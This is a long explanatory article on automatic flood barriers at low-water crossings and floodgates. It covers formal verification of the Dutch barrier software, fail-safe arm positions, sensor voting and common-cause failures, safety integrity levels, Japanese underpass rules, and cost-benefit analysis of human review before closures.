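The barrier's engineers also used formal methods, which describe software mathematically so that a computer can check statements about its behaviour. *Software Engineering with Formal Methods* (Wijbrans, Buve and colleagues, 2008) reviewed this work after BOS's first ten years in service. Formal methods were one of several techniques used to bring BOS to the highest safety integrity level, a grade for how reliable a protective system must be.

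A correct specification does not guarantee a correct program. The developers specified BOS formally but translated the specification into code informally. Beers and colleagues report that a later study of the component that determines whether the water is too high found discrepancies between the code and the specification.

Beers and colleagues examined BesW because Rijkswaterstaat plans to replace the barrier's control software. They turned a design document containing 15,000 lines of low-level code into a formal model with about 5 × 10¹⁴ possible states, then checked 40 statements about it. One statement, for example, was that the software treats a dock door as open only if at least two switches show that it is. Of the 40 statements, 36 held as first worded, three held after rewording, and one described a function that the designers had since dropped. One of the three reworded statements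 contained an error that the barrier's experts had planted to see whether the method would find it.

The researchers also found a design fault. When some pumps break down, the software can switch on more pumps than the electricity supply allows, so one failure could lead to another. Ordinary tests could easily miss this because it happens only with certain combinations of broken pumps. However, the researchers limited the water levels and pump failures they considered, and others can't repeat the check because Rijkswaterstaat keeps the full model secret for national security.

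A simple road barrier needs no such effort. Suppose its sensor can read low, high or nothing, its arm can be up, moving, down or stuck, its power can be on or off, and its control can be automatic or manual. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, and an engineer can write what the barrier should do in each on two sheets of paper. Being able to list every case is a good reason to keep the program small. But neither the list nor a proof can show that the sensor is mounted in the wrong place.

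### What cheap barriers can do better

Small barriers have one great advantage over the Maeslant barrier, which is that a county can test them often. To be 95 percent confident that a device fails less than once in 100 closures, its owner needs an unbroken run of successes:

- closures needed = ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) = 298

With one test a year, the Maeslant barrier would need almost three centuries to complete about 300 closures. A county that tests 20 identical arms every month would complete them in 15 months. Each test should start with water at the sensor, since pressing a button checks only the motor. The tests would still overstate reliability in severe floods, because they don't include debris like the shopping cart and tree trunks that hit the equipment in Austin's 2019 flood.

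The Dutch research also gives a reason to repair a damaged barrier before the next season. If closures came at random, once in ten years on average, two would fall within a month of each other about once in 1,200 years. Van den Brink and de Goederen find that this happens about once in 150 years, because storms tend to come in groups. Their estimate is uncertain by more than a factor of two, but even half the effect would matter. Floods on small creeks may not cluster in the same way, although Hays County had two record floods within five months.

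Automatic closures also create work for staff. Rijkswaterstaat's *Evaluatie Voorliggende Keringen* (2026) reports that managers of the Ramspol barrier, which closes several times a year, are studying other trigger levels because unwanted summer closures put too much strain on the operating teams. A county that has to send someone to raise the arm after every closure will face the same problem, which eventually left Graytown Road without an arm.

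### Gates where people still decide

Staff decide when to close the Smith Canal Gate in Stockton, California, a 50-foot-wide barrier between the San Joaquin River and thousands of homes. CBS News' *Stockton's Smith Canal Gate officially closes for first time to prevent flooding* reports that they first closed it to prevent flooding when the water reached 8 feet during a spell of rain and unusually high tides. They reopened it at 10 p.m. that day, and the agency planned to close it from 2 p.m. to 11 p.m. the next day. The agency's director, Darren Suen, said there was no imminent danger.

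Human review has few drawbacks at a gate like this. Tides are predictable, so staff can choose the closing hours a day ahead, and they can weigh river gauges, tides and rain together without a formula. An unnecessary closure mostly inconveniences boaters. The gate was part of a project that cost nearly $100 million, so paying people to watch the gauges adds relatively little to the expense. A county with a hundred cheap crossings doesn't have the time or staff to review closures this way.

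A human decision can fail even with plenty of notice, as happened in Venice in December 2020. The city's flood barrier, MOSE, has hinged gates that lie on the sea bed and rise when operators pump air into them. The rule at the time was to raise them for a forecast tide of 130 cm or more. On 8 December, the forecast stayed below 130 cm until it was too late to get the barrier ready. The tide reached 138 cm and the city flooded, although the gates were in working order.

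A computer with the same forecast and the same rule would also have left the gates down. Venice is therefore weak evidence for removing people from the decision, and better evidence against a rule that ignores forecast uncertainty. If the forecast is 125 cm and its errors have a standard deviation of 10 cm, the tide has a 31 percent chance of passing 130 cm. The Maeslant barrier could not have reacted immediately to a late change either. During Pia, the port had two hours to stop shipping, and the gates took another 80 minutes to settle on the river bed.

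### Gates that the water closes

Some floodgates close without a sensor, electricity or a decision on the day. In one common design, a hollow panel lies flat in a recess across a road or doorway. Floodwater runs into the recess through a grate and floats the panel up on its hinge until it stands upright and blocks the opening. One centimetre of water weighs 10 kg per square metre, so a panel that weighs 60 kg per square metre starts to rise when the water under it is 6 cm deep. The height of the grate sets the trigger level.

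Drains often have an even simpler version, a hinged flap at the outlet. Water from inside pushes the flap open, and a rising river pushes it shut.

A floating panel avoids many of the faults that make cheap sensors unreliable. Fog, spiders and a flat battery can't raise it or hold it down. Nobody has to go to it during a flood, as the operators of Japan's coastal gates did in 2011. But it can't close before the water arrives or report to staff that it has closed. Silt in the recess can jam it, and a parked car is far too heavy for it to lift. It suits the entrance to a car park or subway better than a road, where cars may be driving across as the panel rises. The owner can add a cheap sensor that only reports whether the panel has closed, and a fault in that sensor will not affect the closure.

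Motor-driven flood boards do a similar job, but upkeep is again a problem. On 12 September 2025, water flooded an underground car park in Yokkaichi, central Japan. The managers of Japan's 14 state-run underground car parks then checked their flood boards. *Results of the Flood Board Check at State-Run Underground Car Parks* (Japan's transport ministry, 2025) reports faults at two car parks besides Yokkaichi, in Matsuyama's only board and one of Harimaya's 11. The count excludes powered boards that staff can also put up by hand, so more motors may have been broken.

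If even one of the 11 boards fails to close, water can get into the car park through that opening. If each board has a 98 percent chance of closing and the faults are independent, all 11 close only 80 percent of the time (0.98¹¹). For all 11 to close 99 times in 100, each board could fail only about once in 1,100 times. The same calculation applies to floating panels, but they have fewer parts to break.

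The ministry said it had already arranged the repairs and that national highway offices would put out sandbags at the two car parks when needed because of the weather. Until the repairs are done, those entrances again depend on someone watching the forecast and getting there in time.

### Why opening a gate is different

Two accidents in North America show what happens when automatic equipment releases water by mistake. Early on 14 December 2005, pumps overfilled the upper reservoir at Taum Sauk, a hydroelectric plant in Missouri. Water spilled over the embankment and washed part of it away, and more than a billion gallons (about 4 million cubic metres) poured down the mountain in under half an hour. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent, whose family survived.

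Investigators for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which licensed the plant, found that the level sensors were in the wrong place. The pressure sensors that controlled the pumps sat inside pipes that had come loose and shifted upwards. With less water above them, the sensors reported a lower level than the real one:

- reported level = true level − distance the sensor has risen

Backup probes should have stopped the pumps when water touched them, but the probes sat higher than the lowest part of the reservoir wall, so the water ran over the wall first. Staff had noticed weeks earlier that the readings were off and had adjusted the software to compensate instead of fixing the pipes.

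A cheap pressure sensor can fail in the same way. If one at a low-water crossing works loose and rises 20 cm, a barrier set to close at 15 cm of water will close at 35 cm, when a typical car can already float. A technician who tested the sensor by pouring water over it would see the barrier drop and conclude that the system worked. The test has to compare the sensor's reading with the depth at the lowest point of the road.

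At Taum Sauk, a wrong reading kept an action going when it should have stopped, but a control system can also start an action by mistake. On 1 October 2020, a spillway gate at Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver opened unexpectedly and sent a surge down the Capilano River, killing a father and son who were fishing there. Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that runs the dam, blamed human error in the programming of the gate's control system.

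A calculation with round numbers shows why the people downstream had so little chance. Suppose that a gate releases 100 cubic metres a second into a channel 20 metres wide, and that the water flows at 2 metres a second:

- added depth = 100 / (20 × 2) = 2.5 metres

If the front of the surge moves at 3 metres a second, it reaches someone 500 metres downstream in under three minutes. Someone standing in a river on a dry day may not know there is a gate upstream and has no rain or rising water to warn them, whereas a driver at a falsely closed road can see the barrier and turn round.

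The Dutch barriers open under computer control without causing such surges because the water is nearly level on both sides when they do. By about 02:00 on the night of storm Pia, the river had risen above the falling sea, and the Maeslant gates were afloat again by about 04:00. The team at the Eastern Scheldt barrier, farther south, was unsure for hours whether the sea would fall far enough between two high tides. The water did level out, and the barrier opened. BesW applies the same rule to the dock doors, which open only when the water level in the dock matches the river's.

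A dam's owner can't wait for the water on both sides of a gate to level before opening it, because the reservoir is always higher than the river below. The owner can make the gate move slowly and sound a siren first. If the gate in the example took half an hour to open fully, the water would rise by about 8 cm a minute, and most people could walk out of the river. Having a person review the command would help too, since an operator rarely has to open a gate within seconds.

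But keeping a gate shut can also be dangerous. If the Maeslant barrier failed to reopen, the Rhine would fill the area behind it. According to Rijkswaterstaat's 2026 evaluation, Dutch law limits the chance that the barrier fails to close, but not the chance that it fails to open. The evaluation says the barrier's managers have information about this second risk, and recommends measurable requirements wherever opening affects flood safety. Leaving a road barrier down, by contrast, only prolongs the detour.

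Intruders can also open gates that take commands over a network. In April 2025 they opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, western Norway, releasing water for about four hours. Nobody was hurt. Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. Human review doesn't protect a gate if an intruder can send commands straight to the motor, but a mechanical limit on how fast the gate opens works whether the command comes from a fault, a programming mistake or an intruder. Road barriers with their own edge sensors are less vulnerable, because the county can block all commands from the network and have someone at the site raise the arm.

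## What should the device do when part of it fails?

A barrier arm with a flat battery or a broken sensor is still either up or down, and drivers will act on what they see. Its safe state is the position it should take when its sensors, power or communications are no longer reliable. In a fail-safe design, the fault itself moves the arm into that position.

No single position is always safe in a flood. A lowered barrier arm can trap a car in rising water or block an ambulance, and a shut floodgate can hold rainwater inside the town it protects. The designer therefore has to choose separate safe positions for road entrances, road exits and floodgates.

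### The way in

At the entrance, the arm should usually fall, even though this will mostly close dry roads. Suppose that a crossing has four floods a year and that the water stays dangerous for three hours each time:

- share of the year with dangerous water = 12 / 8,760 = 0.14 percent

Faults are more common in storms, but only 12 percent of them would occur during floods even if a fault were 100 times as likely in an hour of flood as in any other hour.

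If part of a road barrier fails, the arm should still come down. Drivers who see a lowered arm will take a detour even if the closure is false, but they can't see a missed closure because a raised arm looks the same whether or not the barrier works. On Graytown Road, a family apparently took the absence of a lowered arm as a sign of safety.

If closing the road forces a long detour, particularly if the road leads to a hospital, the county could make the safe state depend on the weather. On a dry day, a fault would leave the arm up and alert a repair crew. Once the weather service issued a heavy rain warning, any remaining fault would lower the arm. A barrier that has lost its link to the weather service would also have to close. Ambulance crews need a key or radio code that raises the arm, so that a broken sensor doesn't hold them up on a dry road.

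### The way out

A car already between the arms needs an open exit. Railway crossings have the same problem if gates block the lanes leading off the tracks as well as those leading onto them. For these crossings, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), the national manual for traffic signs, signals and gates, requires entrance arms to fail in the down position and exit arms to fail in the up position. The edition took effect on 18 January 2024 (Federal Register, 2023), and the agency has since made technical corrections and editorial changes (*MUTCD 11th Edition, Revision 1 Supplemental Summary of Changes*).

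As an exception, the manual allows exit arms to fail in the down position if the crossing has remote monitoring that can report faults. This would be risky at a flooded road. Staff would get an alarm that the arm is stuck, but a crew 20 minutes away would arrive too late to help a driver whose car will float in seven minutes.

FHWA also describes two ways to decide when a working exit arm should come down. A timed arm comes down after a fixed delay, long enough for a vehicle to clear the tracks. The timing of a dynamic arm depends on whether detectors find a vehicle between the gates. Detectors suit a flooded road better, since a driver may stop or try to turn round. If a detector fails, the controller should treat the space as occupied and keep the exit open.

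In Grand Prairie, Texas, the gates on Carrier Parkway block traffic in both directions when Cottonwood Creek floods the road. City staff tell drivers caught between the gates to stay calm and drive slowly uphill towards the closed gate. A sensor on the gate detects the car, and the gate rises to let it out and closes again behind it.

Whether a car has time to get out this way depends on how fast the water rises. A car 50 metres from the gate, moving at 5 metres a second, takes ten seconds to reach it. FHWA recommends that railway gates rise in 12 seconds or less, so the driver could be waiting until 22 seconds after setting off. Suppose the gates close at 15 cm of water and the car floats at 34 cm:

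- water rising 2.7 cm a minute, as in the Busan calculation: about seven minutes to escape
- water rising 2.5 cm a second, as in the Osong calculation: less than eight seconds to escape

The Grand Prairie arrangement would work in the slower flood but not in the faster one. It also depends on power and a working vehicle sensor, either of which the flood may have disabled. A hinge that gives way when a car pushes from the inside would let drivers out without electricity.

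A simpler solution is to leave out exit arms. If each arm covers only the lanes approaching the water, trapped cars can leave on the other side of the road, but other drivers can use the same gap to get in. At railway crossings, highway agencies may discourage this with a raised island between the lanes, which FHWA recommends be at least 60 feet (18 metres) long where there is room. On a narrow rural road without space for an island, leaving the gap is still probably better than adding an exit arm, because a driver who steers through the gap knows that the road is closed, whereas a trapped driver may have entered before the arm moved.

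### Which side of the gate is wetter?

For a floodgate on a drain or small river, the safe state depends on which side has the higher water. Suppose that rain of 30 mm an hour falls on one square kilometre of town, all of it runs off, and it collects behind a shut gate on five hectares of low ground:

- water arriving each hour = 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 cubic metres
- rise each hour = 30,000 / 50,000 = 60 cm

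A floodgate that shuts whenever it has a fault could flood the town by trapping water inside while the river is low, and one that opens could let the river in. A controller with a sensor on each side can shut the gate when the water outside is higher and open it when the water inside is higher, but it can't make that comparison if either sensor fails. The hinged flaps on many drains open and shut in the same way without sensors.

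A motor-driven gate without a flap has no good automatic response to a failed sensor. It should stay where it is and alert staff, who need a hand crank they can reach. If the town's pumps can keep up with the rain, the gate can shut instead, because the pumps will remove the water it traps in the town. The pumps then need their own backup power, or one power cut will both shut the gate and stop them.

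| Equipment | Safe state | Main danger of that position | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrance arm | Down | It delays an ambulance | A key or radio code for crews |
| Exit arm | Up | Drivers enter on the wrong side | A raised island between the lanes |
| Warning lights | Flashing | Drivers stop believing them | Quick repairs |
| Gate on a town drain | Wherever it is | Water rises on one side | A flap, a hand crank or pumps |
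| Dam gate | Wherever it is | The reservoir keeps rising | A separate overflow |

### How a fault brings the arm down

A motor can raise a barrier arm and an electric brake can hold it up. If the power fails, the brake releases and the arm falls under its own weight, slowed by a damper. But the brake uses power all year. A brake that draws 5 watts uses 120 watt-hours a day, so a 1,200 watt-hour battery that powered nothing else could hold the arm up for ten days without sun.

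The battery also prevents a brief power cut from closing the road. FHWA requires the flashing lights at railway crossings to run on batteries, either all the time or as a backup. At a flooded road, the controller should lower the arm while the battery still has enough charge to run the lights and send staff the reason for the closure.

A broken sensor is harder to detect than a power cut. The ALERT stations in Bexar County transmit when the water level changes, so silence can mean either a steady level or a dead station. To distinguish the two, a sensor can send an "alive" signal at regular intervals. If the signal stops, the controller treats this as high water.

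The controller can't react to every lost message, though. Suppose that the sensor sends one message a minute, that 1 percent of messages get lost at random, and that the arm falls after three losses in a row:

- false closures a year = 0.01³ × 525,600 = about 0.5

With a limit of five missed messages, random losses would almost never close the road, but the controller would take five minutes to detect a dead sensor. Real losses come in clusters because a storm or a failed gateway can block many messages in a row. A cable between the sensor and the barrier avoids most of these losses, which is another advantage of an edge sensor beside the road.

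An alive signal proves only that the sensor can transmit. A float switch jammed in the low position could keep reporting a dry road every minute, so the message should include a measurement the controller can check. If an ultrasonic sensor suddenly measures the street as a metre farther away than yesterday, something is wrong with the sensor or its mounting.

Railways use a related check on the wiring between a crossing and nearby traffic lights. One circuit is normally open and the other normally closed, and both should switch when a train approaches. If both are open or both are closed, the wiring has a fault. The approaching train also cuts the current instead of switching it on, so a broken wire has the same effect as a train. A flood sensor can work the same way, with current flowing only while the road is dry.

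Once the arm is down, it should stay there until someone resets it. Bexar County's separate on and off levels stop waves from moving the arm repeatedly, but they don't help when the controller restarts after a power cut. If it restarts with the arm up, it could reopen a flooded road. A latching controller avoids this by saving the closed state in memory that survives a power cut.

The controller also has to check where the arm is. A switch on the motor shows that the motor has turned, but a truck may have snapped off the arm. A thin wire along the arm can detect this because it breaks when the arm does. FHWA describes a circuit at railway crossings that keeps the nearby traffic light green until the gate is fully down, so that cars can leave the tracks. If the gate is broken or stuck, the light must stay green until the train has entered the crossing. If the arm sticks at a flooded road,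 the controller should keep the warning lights flashing and call a crew with barricades. Staff should not mark the road as closed on public maps just because the controller sent the command.

People at the site need a manual override that is above flood level, works without the network, and sends a message to the control room when used. If a technician switches off automatic closure on a dry day to stop repeated false closures, the controller should switch it back on after a few hours or keep sending reminders. Otherwise the road may be unprotected in the next storm without anyone but the technician knowing.

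### Why testing once a year is not enough

These checks don't catch every fault, so staff also have to test the whole barrier regularly. A fault that appears at a random time between two tests stays hidden for half the interval on average. For a sensor that develops one such fault every ten years:

- chance that a flood finds it broken, with one test a year = 0.1 × 1/2 = 5 percent
- chance with one test a month = 0.1 × 1/24 = 0.4 percent

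The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a protective system does not work when it is needed. Testing monthly instead of yearly reduces this probability as much as buying a sensor that breaks a twelfth as often. But this comparison leaves out faults that the flood itself causes and assumes that the test finds every fault.

After the Chiba floods, Japan's transport ministry published a rare count of faults in backup power and drainage. From 14 to 21 August 2026, officials checked whether these systems would start automatically in a power cut at 102 flood-prone places on national highways. *Emergency Inspection Results After the Murata-cho Underpass Flooding* (2026) reports faults at three of the places, or 2.9 percent. Staff had already repaired the faults at two. At the third, they planned to close the road in advance or have someone ready to switch over by hand.

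With only 102 places, the true fault rate could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8 percent. The count also excludes Murata-cho itself.

### Close automatically, reopen by hand

A barrier should wait for a person to reopen the road, because the delay usually does little harm. A depth sensor also can't detect a hole or debris, and Bexar County chose its trial cameras for that reason.

Officials in Taichung, Taiwan, make the same distinction. Under the *Standard Operating Procedure for Closing Vehicle Underpasses* (2025) in the city's Qingshui District, barriers start automatically when conditions reach the closing standard. Staff must inspect an underpass, with specialist help if necessary, before the commander at the scene or a deputy orders it reopened.

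Each automatic closure therefore creates a job for a person. Suppose that one storm closes 25 roads, that two crews share the work of reopening them, and that each road takes 45 minutes, including the drive:

- time to reopen every road = 25 × 45 / 2 = about 9.4 hours

If an officer could inspect each road by camera and raise the arm remotely in five minutes, reopening all 25 roads would take just over two hours. Some sites would still need a crew, because the camera might show debris or it might be too dark to see the road.

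Slow reopening can also make drivers less likely to obey. Someone who passes a dry, closed road on the way to work and again on the way home may steer round the arm next time. The controller can help by sending the officer a message with a camera picture once the water has stayed below the lower level for, say, half an hour. The officer would then decide whether to reopen the road, although the barrier would close it without approval and report afterwards.

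Graytown Road is a reason for a county to find the staff for this work before installing the arms. Automatic reopening may be acceptable at a few sites, such as an underpass with a concrete floor where water collects but doesn't flow. Even there, two different sensors should both show that the road is dry, and a camera should show that no car has stalled inside.

### Two sensors or three?

If a crossing has several sensors, the county needs a rule for what the arm does when they disagree, which engineers call voting. Suppose each sensor misses 5 percent of floods and gives a false alarm in 2 percent of storms, and the sensors fail independently.

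If the arm closes when any one of two sensors reports high water:

- missed floods = 0.05² = 0.25 percent
- false alarms = 1 − 0.98² = 3.96 percent

If both sensors have to report high water:

- missed floods = 1 − 0.95² = 9.75 percent
- false alarms = 0.02² = 0.04 percent

If two of three sensors have to report high water:

- missed floods = 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.725 percent
- false alarms = 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = about 0.12 percent

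In a county with 25 barriers and 20 storms a year, closing a road when either of two sensors signals a flood causes about 20 false closures a year, and someone has to reopen the road after each one. Requiring signals from two of three sensors would reduce this to fewer than one a year, while the barriers would still miss fewer than one flood in 100. A third $300 sensor adds little to the cost of an $80,000 gate, so requiring two of three is usually the best choice. Closing on a signal from either of two sensors makes more sense where water rises fast and the detour is short.

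Requiring both sensors to agree is a poor rule for closing a road because it misses nearly twice as many floods as a single sensor, although it almost eliminates false alarms. The emergency generator at Murata-cho likewise needed two signals to start. If each signal failed to arrive 5 percent of the time, the generator would stay off in almost one power cut in ten. In their interim report, the investigators recommended considering a generator that starts on the power-cut signal alone, or one that also starts when it receives no water-level reading.

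The voting rule also has to cover a sensor that has stopped sending. Under a two-of-three rule, a controller that counts silence as high water will close the road if either of the other two sensors reports a flood. The chance of a missed flood would then be 0.25 percent. If the controller ignored the silent sensor and still required two high readings, the chance would be 9.75 percent. Counting silence as high water causes more false closures until someone replaces the sensor, so a quick repair matters.

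### When one event breaks them all

The low figures above depend on the sensors failing independently. In a common-cause failure, one event disables several supposedly independent parts. A tree trunk can tear three sensors off the same pole, or a technician can enter the wrong road height for all three.

A simple way to estimate the effect is to assume that a fixed share of each sensor's errors comes from events that affect all the sensors at once. Engineers call this share the beta factor. If it is 10 percent, half a percentage point of the 5 percent missed by each sensor is common to all of them. For any one of two:

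- missed floods = 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.045² = 0.70 percent

The table repeats the calculation for the other rules and for false alarms, with the same 10 percent share.

| Rule for closing | Missed, independent | Missed, with common cause | False alarms, independent | False alarms, with common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 5% | 5% | 2% | 2% |
| Any one of two | 0.25% | 0.70% | 3.96% | 3.76% |
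| Both of two | 9.75% | 9.25% | 0.04% | 0.23% |
| Two of three | 0.725% | 1.09% | 0.12% | 0.30% |

Common causes nearly triple the missed floods under the any-one-of-two rule. Adding more sensors of the same kind can't solve this. Even with ten sensors and an arm that closes when any one reports high water, the barrier would miss at least 0.5 percent of floods. If common causes account for 30 percent of errors rather than 10, the two-of-three rule misses 1.9 percent of floods. Nobody knows the right share for cheap flood sensors, but 10 percent seems optimistic for three identical units on one pole.

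Using different types of sensors helps more than duplicating one type. An ultrasonic sensor above the road and a pressure sensor below it have few faults in common, and each should have its own battery, pole and radio. In Austin, a flood gauge kept measuring the creek after debris damaged the float switch that was supposed to lower the barrier arms.

Two types of sensor are useful only if the controller can use both. The equipment at Murata-cho could not, so staff had to switch gauges by hand. All the sensors at a crossing also depend on the same controller and arm, and adding sensors does not make those parts less likely to fail.

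### What the safety standard would require

IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. It has four safety integrity levels, each of which limits how often a protective function may fail. For equipment that has to act no more than once a year, the limits apply to the average probability of failure on demand.

| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure on demand |
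|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

A sensor that misses 5 percent of floods appears to fit level 1. But the level applies to the complete function, from the water to the arm. Suppose that the controller fails in 1 percent of floods and the arm sticks in 5 percent:

- with one sensor: 5 + 1 + 5 = about 11 percent, too high for level 1
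- with two of three sensors and the common causes above: 1.1 + 1 + 5 = about 7 percent, within level 1

After the county adds the extra sensors, the arm causes most of the remaining failures. The barrier can't reach level 2 until the arm fails less than once in 100 floods, however good the sensors are.

Many low-water crossings flood more than once a year, and for these the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. Level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A single sensor that develops a hidden fault every ten years would just miss that limit, and faults in the controller and the arm would raise the failure rate further.

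Cheap sensors fall further short on evidence. To claim a level, a maker has to show how often the device fails dangerously and how many of those failures its own checks detect. The standard also requires a controlled process for designing, changing and testing the software. If a design has no backup and too many of its dangerous faults stay hidden, the standard limits the level the maker can claim for it. An accuracy test like the one in Charlotte doesn't provide this evidence.

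If every $300 sensor had to be certified, a county probably could no longer afford to install several. The county can still use the standard's method by adding up the failures of the whole chain, recording each fault and testing often enough to find hidden ones. Meeting a higher level of the standard would not stop drivers from steering round a lowered arm. If one driver in five does so, a barrier that never failed would still leave about a fifth of the original danger, assuming those drivers face the same risk as everyone else. At such a crossing, a longer arm or a raised island may save more lives than a better controller.

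### Japan's rule for broken pumps

On 27 August 2026, two weeks after the Chiba floods, Japan's transport ministry sent road managers across the country *Immediate Measures to Prevent Flooding Accidents at Underpasses* (2026). The ministry asked them to restrict traffic at underpasses if a power cut or pump failure reduced drainage during heavy rain, without waiting for water to collect.

Under the rule, a drainage fault is a reason to close the road. At Murata-cho, the rule would have applied as soon as the power failed, but staff could not have relied on the water-level display to find this out. The ministry therefore asked managers to check that monitoring and alarms keep working during a power cut.

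Officials also asked managers to combine warnings, traffic restrictions and physical barriers so that one broken device could not remove all protection. At underpasses where floods had submerged cars or hurt people, managers were to consider automatic or remote-controlled barriers. They also had to check how to start the generator by hand, and practise with the real equipment, in case it did not start automatically.

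On 6 October, the ministry published the guideline it had promised in the notice. It covers faults in the power supply, equipment and communications (Yokota, 2026, *Can an Underpass Close Before It Floods?*). If a power cut or the loss of monitoring impairs necessary functions during heavy rain, managers may need to restrict traffic before any flooding. They should also prepare manual controls or alternative barriers in case the normal ones fail.

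Jiji Press reported that managers must place each underpass in one of four risk classes. The remote-controlled barriers and advance closures are for the highest class. In some lower classes, managers must restrict traffic promptly once the road floods. This protects drivers less if the pumps fail at night and nobody is watching, so the separate provision for equipment faults may matter most at those underpasses.

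The ministry had begun similar changes at state-run underground car parks in March, after record rain of 123.5 mm in an hour damaged 274 vehicles in Yokkaichi. Its *Flood Guidelines for State-Run Underground Car Parks* (2026) include automatic flood boards, flood sensors and regular joint drills. Managers also have to set closing criteria and publish the results of equipment inspections. Outsiders could then see how often the boards fail their tests, while comparable figures are missing for most road barriers.

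Closing a road because of a fault still takes people. By mid-September, the ministry had expanded advance closures to 22 places on national highways, Yokota writes. But there aren't enough staff to control the traffic, according to *Flooded Underpasses Become Deadly Stretches*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News that draws on the Asahi Shimbun. A remote-controlled barrier reduces that work, but if it is broken, someone has to bring barricades before the water arrives.

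## How can one calculate whether human review is worth its delay?

Human review delays every closure but stops some of the false ones. A county can express both effects in dollars a year and compare them, although it has to guess several of the inputs.

### When is closing worth the cost?

Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule to decide when to act on an uncertain warning. Write C for the cost of acting, L for the loss that acting prevents and p for the probability of danger. Closing the road costs C whether or not the water is dangerous, and leaving it open costs pL on average. The county should therefore close when:

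- p > C/L

In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking when the probability of the event is above 0.1.

To use the rule at a low-water crossing, the county needs a figure for L. The inputs in this example are all assumptions: a car arrives every two minutes, one driver in five enters the flooded road if it is open, one in 200 of those who enter dies, and preventing one death is worth $13 million.

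- harm for each minute the flooded road stays open = 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.005 × $13 million = $6,500

Leaving the road open during a three-hour flood then costs $1.17 million. If a closure costs $500 in detours and staff time, C/L is about 0.0004, so the barrier should close when the chance of danger is above 1 in 2,300. With one car an hour, L falls to $39,000 and the threshold rises to 1.3 percent. Both thresholds are low because a detour costs so little compared with a death.

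*Human versus automation in responding to failures* extends this reasoning to the choice between a person and a machine. For each of them, the method needs the chance of a miss and of a false alarm. It also needs the cost of each error, the benefit of a correct decision and how often the danger occurs. CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, gives a formula that a county could apply to its own log after a season:

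- average cost = (hits × C + false alarms × C + misses × L) / number of forecasts

A late closure counts as a fraction of a miss. If the danger stays the same throughout a three-hour flood, a closure that comes 15 minutes late is a twelfth of a miss.

### What 15 minutes of review costs

Suppose the example crossing floods four times a year, approval takes 15 minutes (including the time before the officer sees the alarm), and the officer catches 90 percent of false closures.

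- deaths from the delay = 4 × 15 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.005 = 0.03 a year
- delay harm = 0.03 × $13 million = $390,000 a year
- benefit of review = 0.9 × $500 = $450 for each false closure
- break-even = 390,000 / 450 = about 870 false closures a year

Human review is worth its delay only if the sensor would wrongly close the road more than twice a day. A county whose sensor errs that often should replace it.

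With one car an hour, the delay harm falls to $13,000 and the break-even to about 29 false closures a year. This assumes that a false closure still costs $500, but part of that cost also depends on traffic. If $200 pays for staff and $300 for the detours of 30 drivers, a false closure affecting one driver costs $210, and the break-even rises to 69. If the whole $500 came from detours, the delay harm and the cost of a false closure would fall in the same proportion, and the break-even would stay at 870. Light traffic therefore favours review only to the extent that a false closure has fixed costs, such as sending someone to raise the arm.

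The calculation also assumes that the officer never refuses a necessary closure. On the busier road, one wrong refusal in every 100 floods would add $46,800 a year to the cost of review.

### Checking the example against Texas

Texas death records imply at most 0.0022 deaths a year at an average low-water crossing. The busy crossing in the example would have 0.36 deaths a year if nobody closed it, or more than 160 times as many. It therefore represents an exceptionally deadly road, or else the assumed chances of entering and dying are too high. A county can avoid guessing those chances by starting from the deaths:

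- value of the deaths at an average crossing = 0.0022 × $13 million = $28,600 a year
- share that falls within the 15-minute delay = 15/180 = 1/12
- delay harm = about $2,400 a year
- break-even = 2,400 / 450 = about 5 false closures a year

A poor sensor, such as one that acts on a single reading, might close the road wrongly ten times a year. At the average crossing, that would justify having an officer review its closures. At a crossing ten times as deadly, the break-even is 53 wrong closures a year, so the same sensor should close the road without review.

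The assumption that deaths are spread evenly over time is also a guess. If every death happened in the first 15 minutes, before anyone had put out barricades, the break-even at the average crossing would be 64. If most happened later, when the water was deeper, it would be below five.

Before hiring a reviewer, the county should try a filter. If waiting for three readings a minute apart removes nine of the ten false closures, it saves $4,500 a year at the average crossing, while the two-minute delay costs about $320. An officer could then save at most another $450, but would add $2,400 in delay costs.

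### Roads that close for avalanches

Road and rail managers in the mountains have used automatic closures for decades, and they have had to make the same choice about review. Sättele, Bründl and Straub (2015), in *Quantifying the effectiveness of early warning systems for natural hazards*, divide such equipment into three classes:

- An alarm system detects an event that has already begun and acts at a fixed threshold, with no person involved.
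- A warning system detects early signs and alerts experts, who decide what to do.
- In a forecasting system, experts study the data at regular intervals and publish a danger level.

A warning system's class depends largely on lead time. Avalanches and debris flows (fast mixtures of water and rock) often start without clear signs, so people near their path need alarm systems. By the end of 2011, Sättele (2015, *Quantifying the Reliability and Effectiveness of Early Warning Systems for Natural Hazards*) had identified 48 local alarm and warning systems in four Swiss cantons. One of them switches on signals beside a road below the Höfijbach, a stream prone to debris flows. High in the valley, a broken tripwire is enough to trigger the signals. Lower down, the equipment triggers them only if a tripwire breaks and the flow is high. Operators get a message and can look through a webcam, but the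 signals switch on without their approval.

At Randa, also in Switzerland, there is no time for review. *An Automated Alarm and Warning System for the Bis Glacier Icefall, Switzerland* (Meier, Jacquemart and colleagues, 2018) explains that a car takes about 30 seconds to cross the danger zone and a train about 60, so the alarm has to come at least that long before the avalanche arrives. In its first year, the radar recorded 800 avalanches at its most sensitive setting. Most were small and stopped far above the road.

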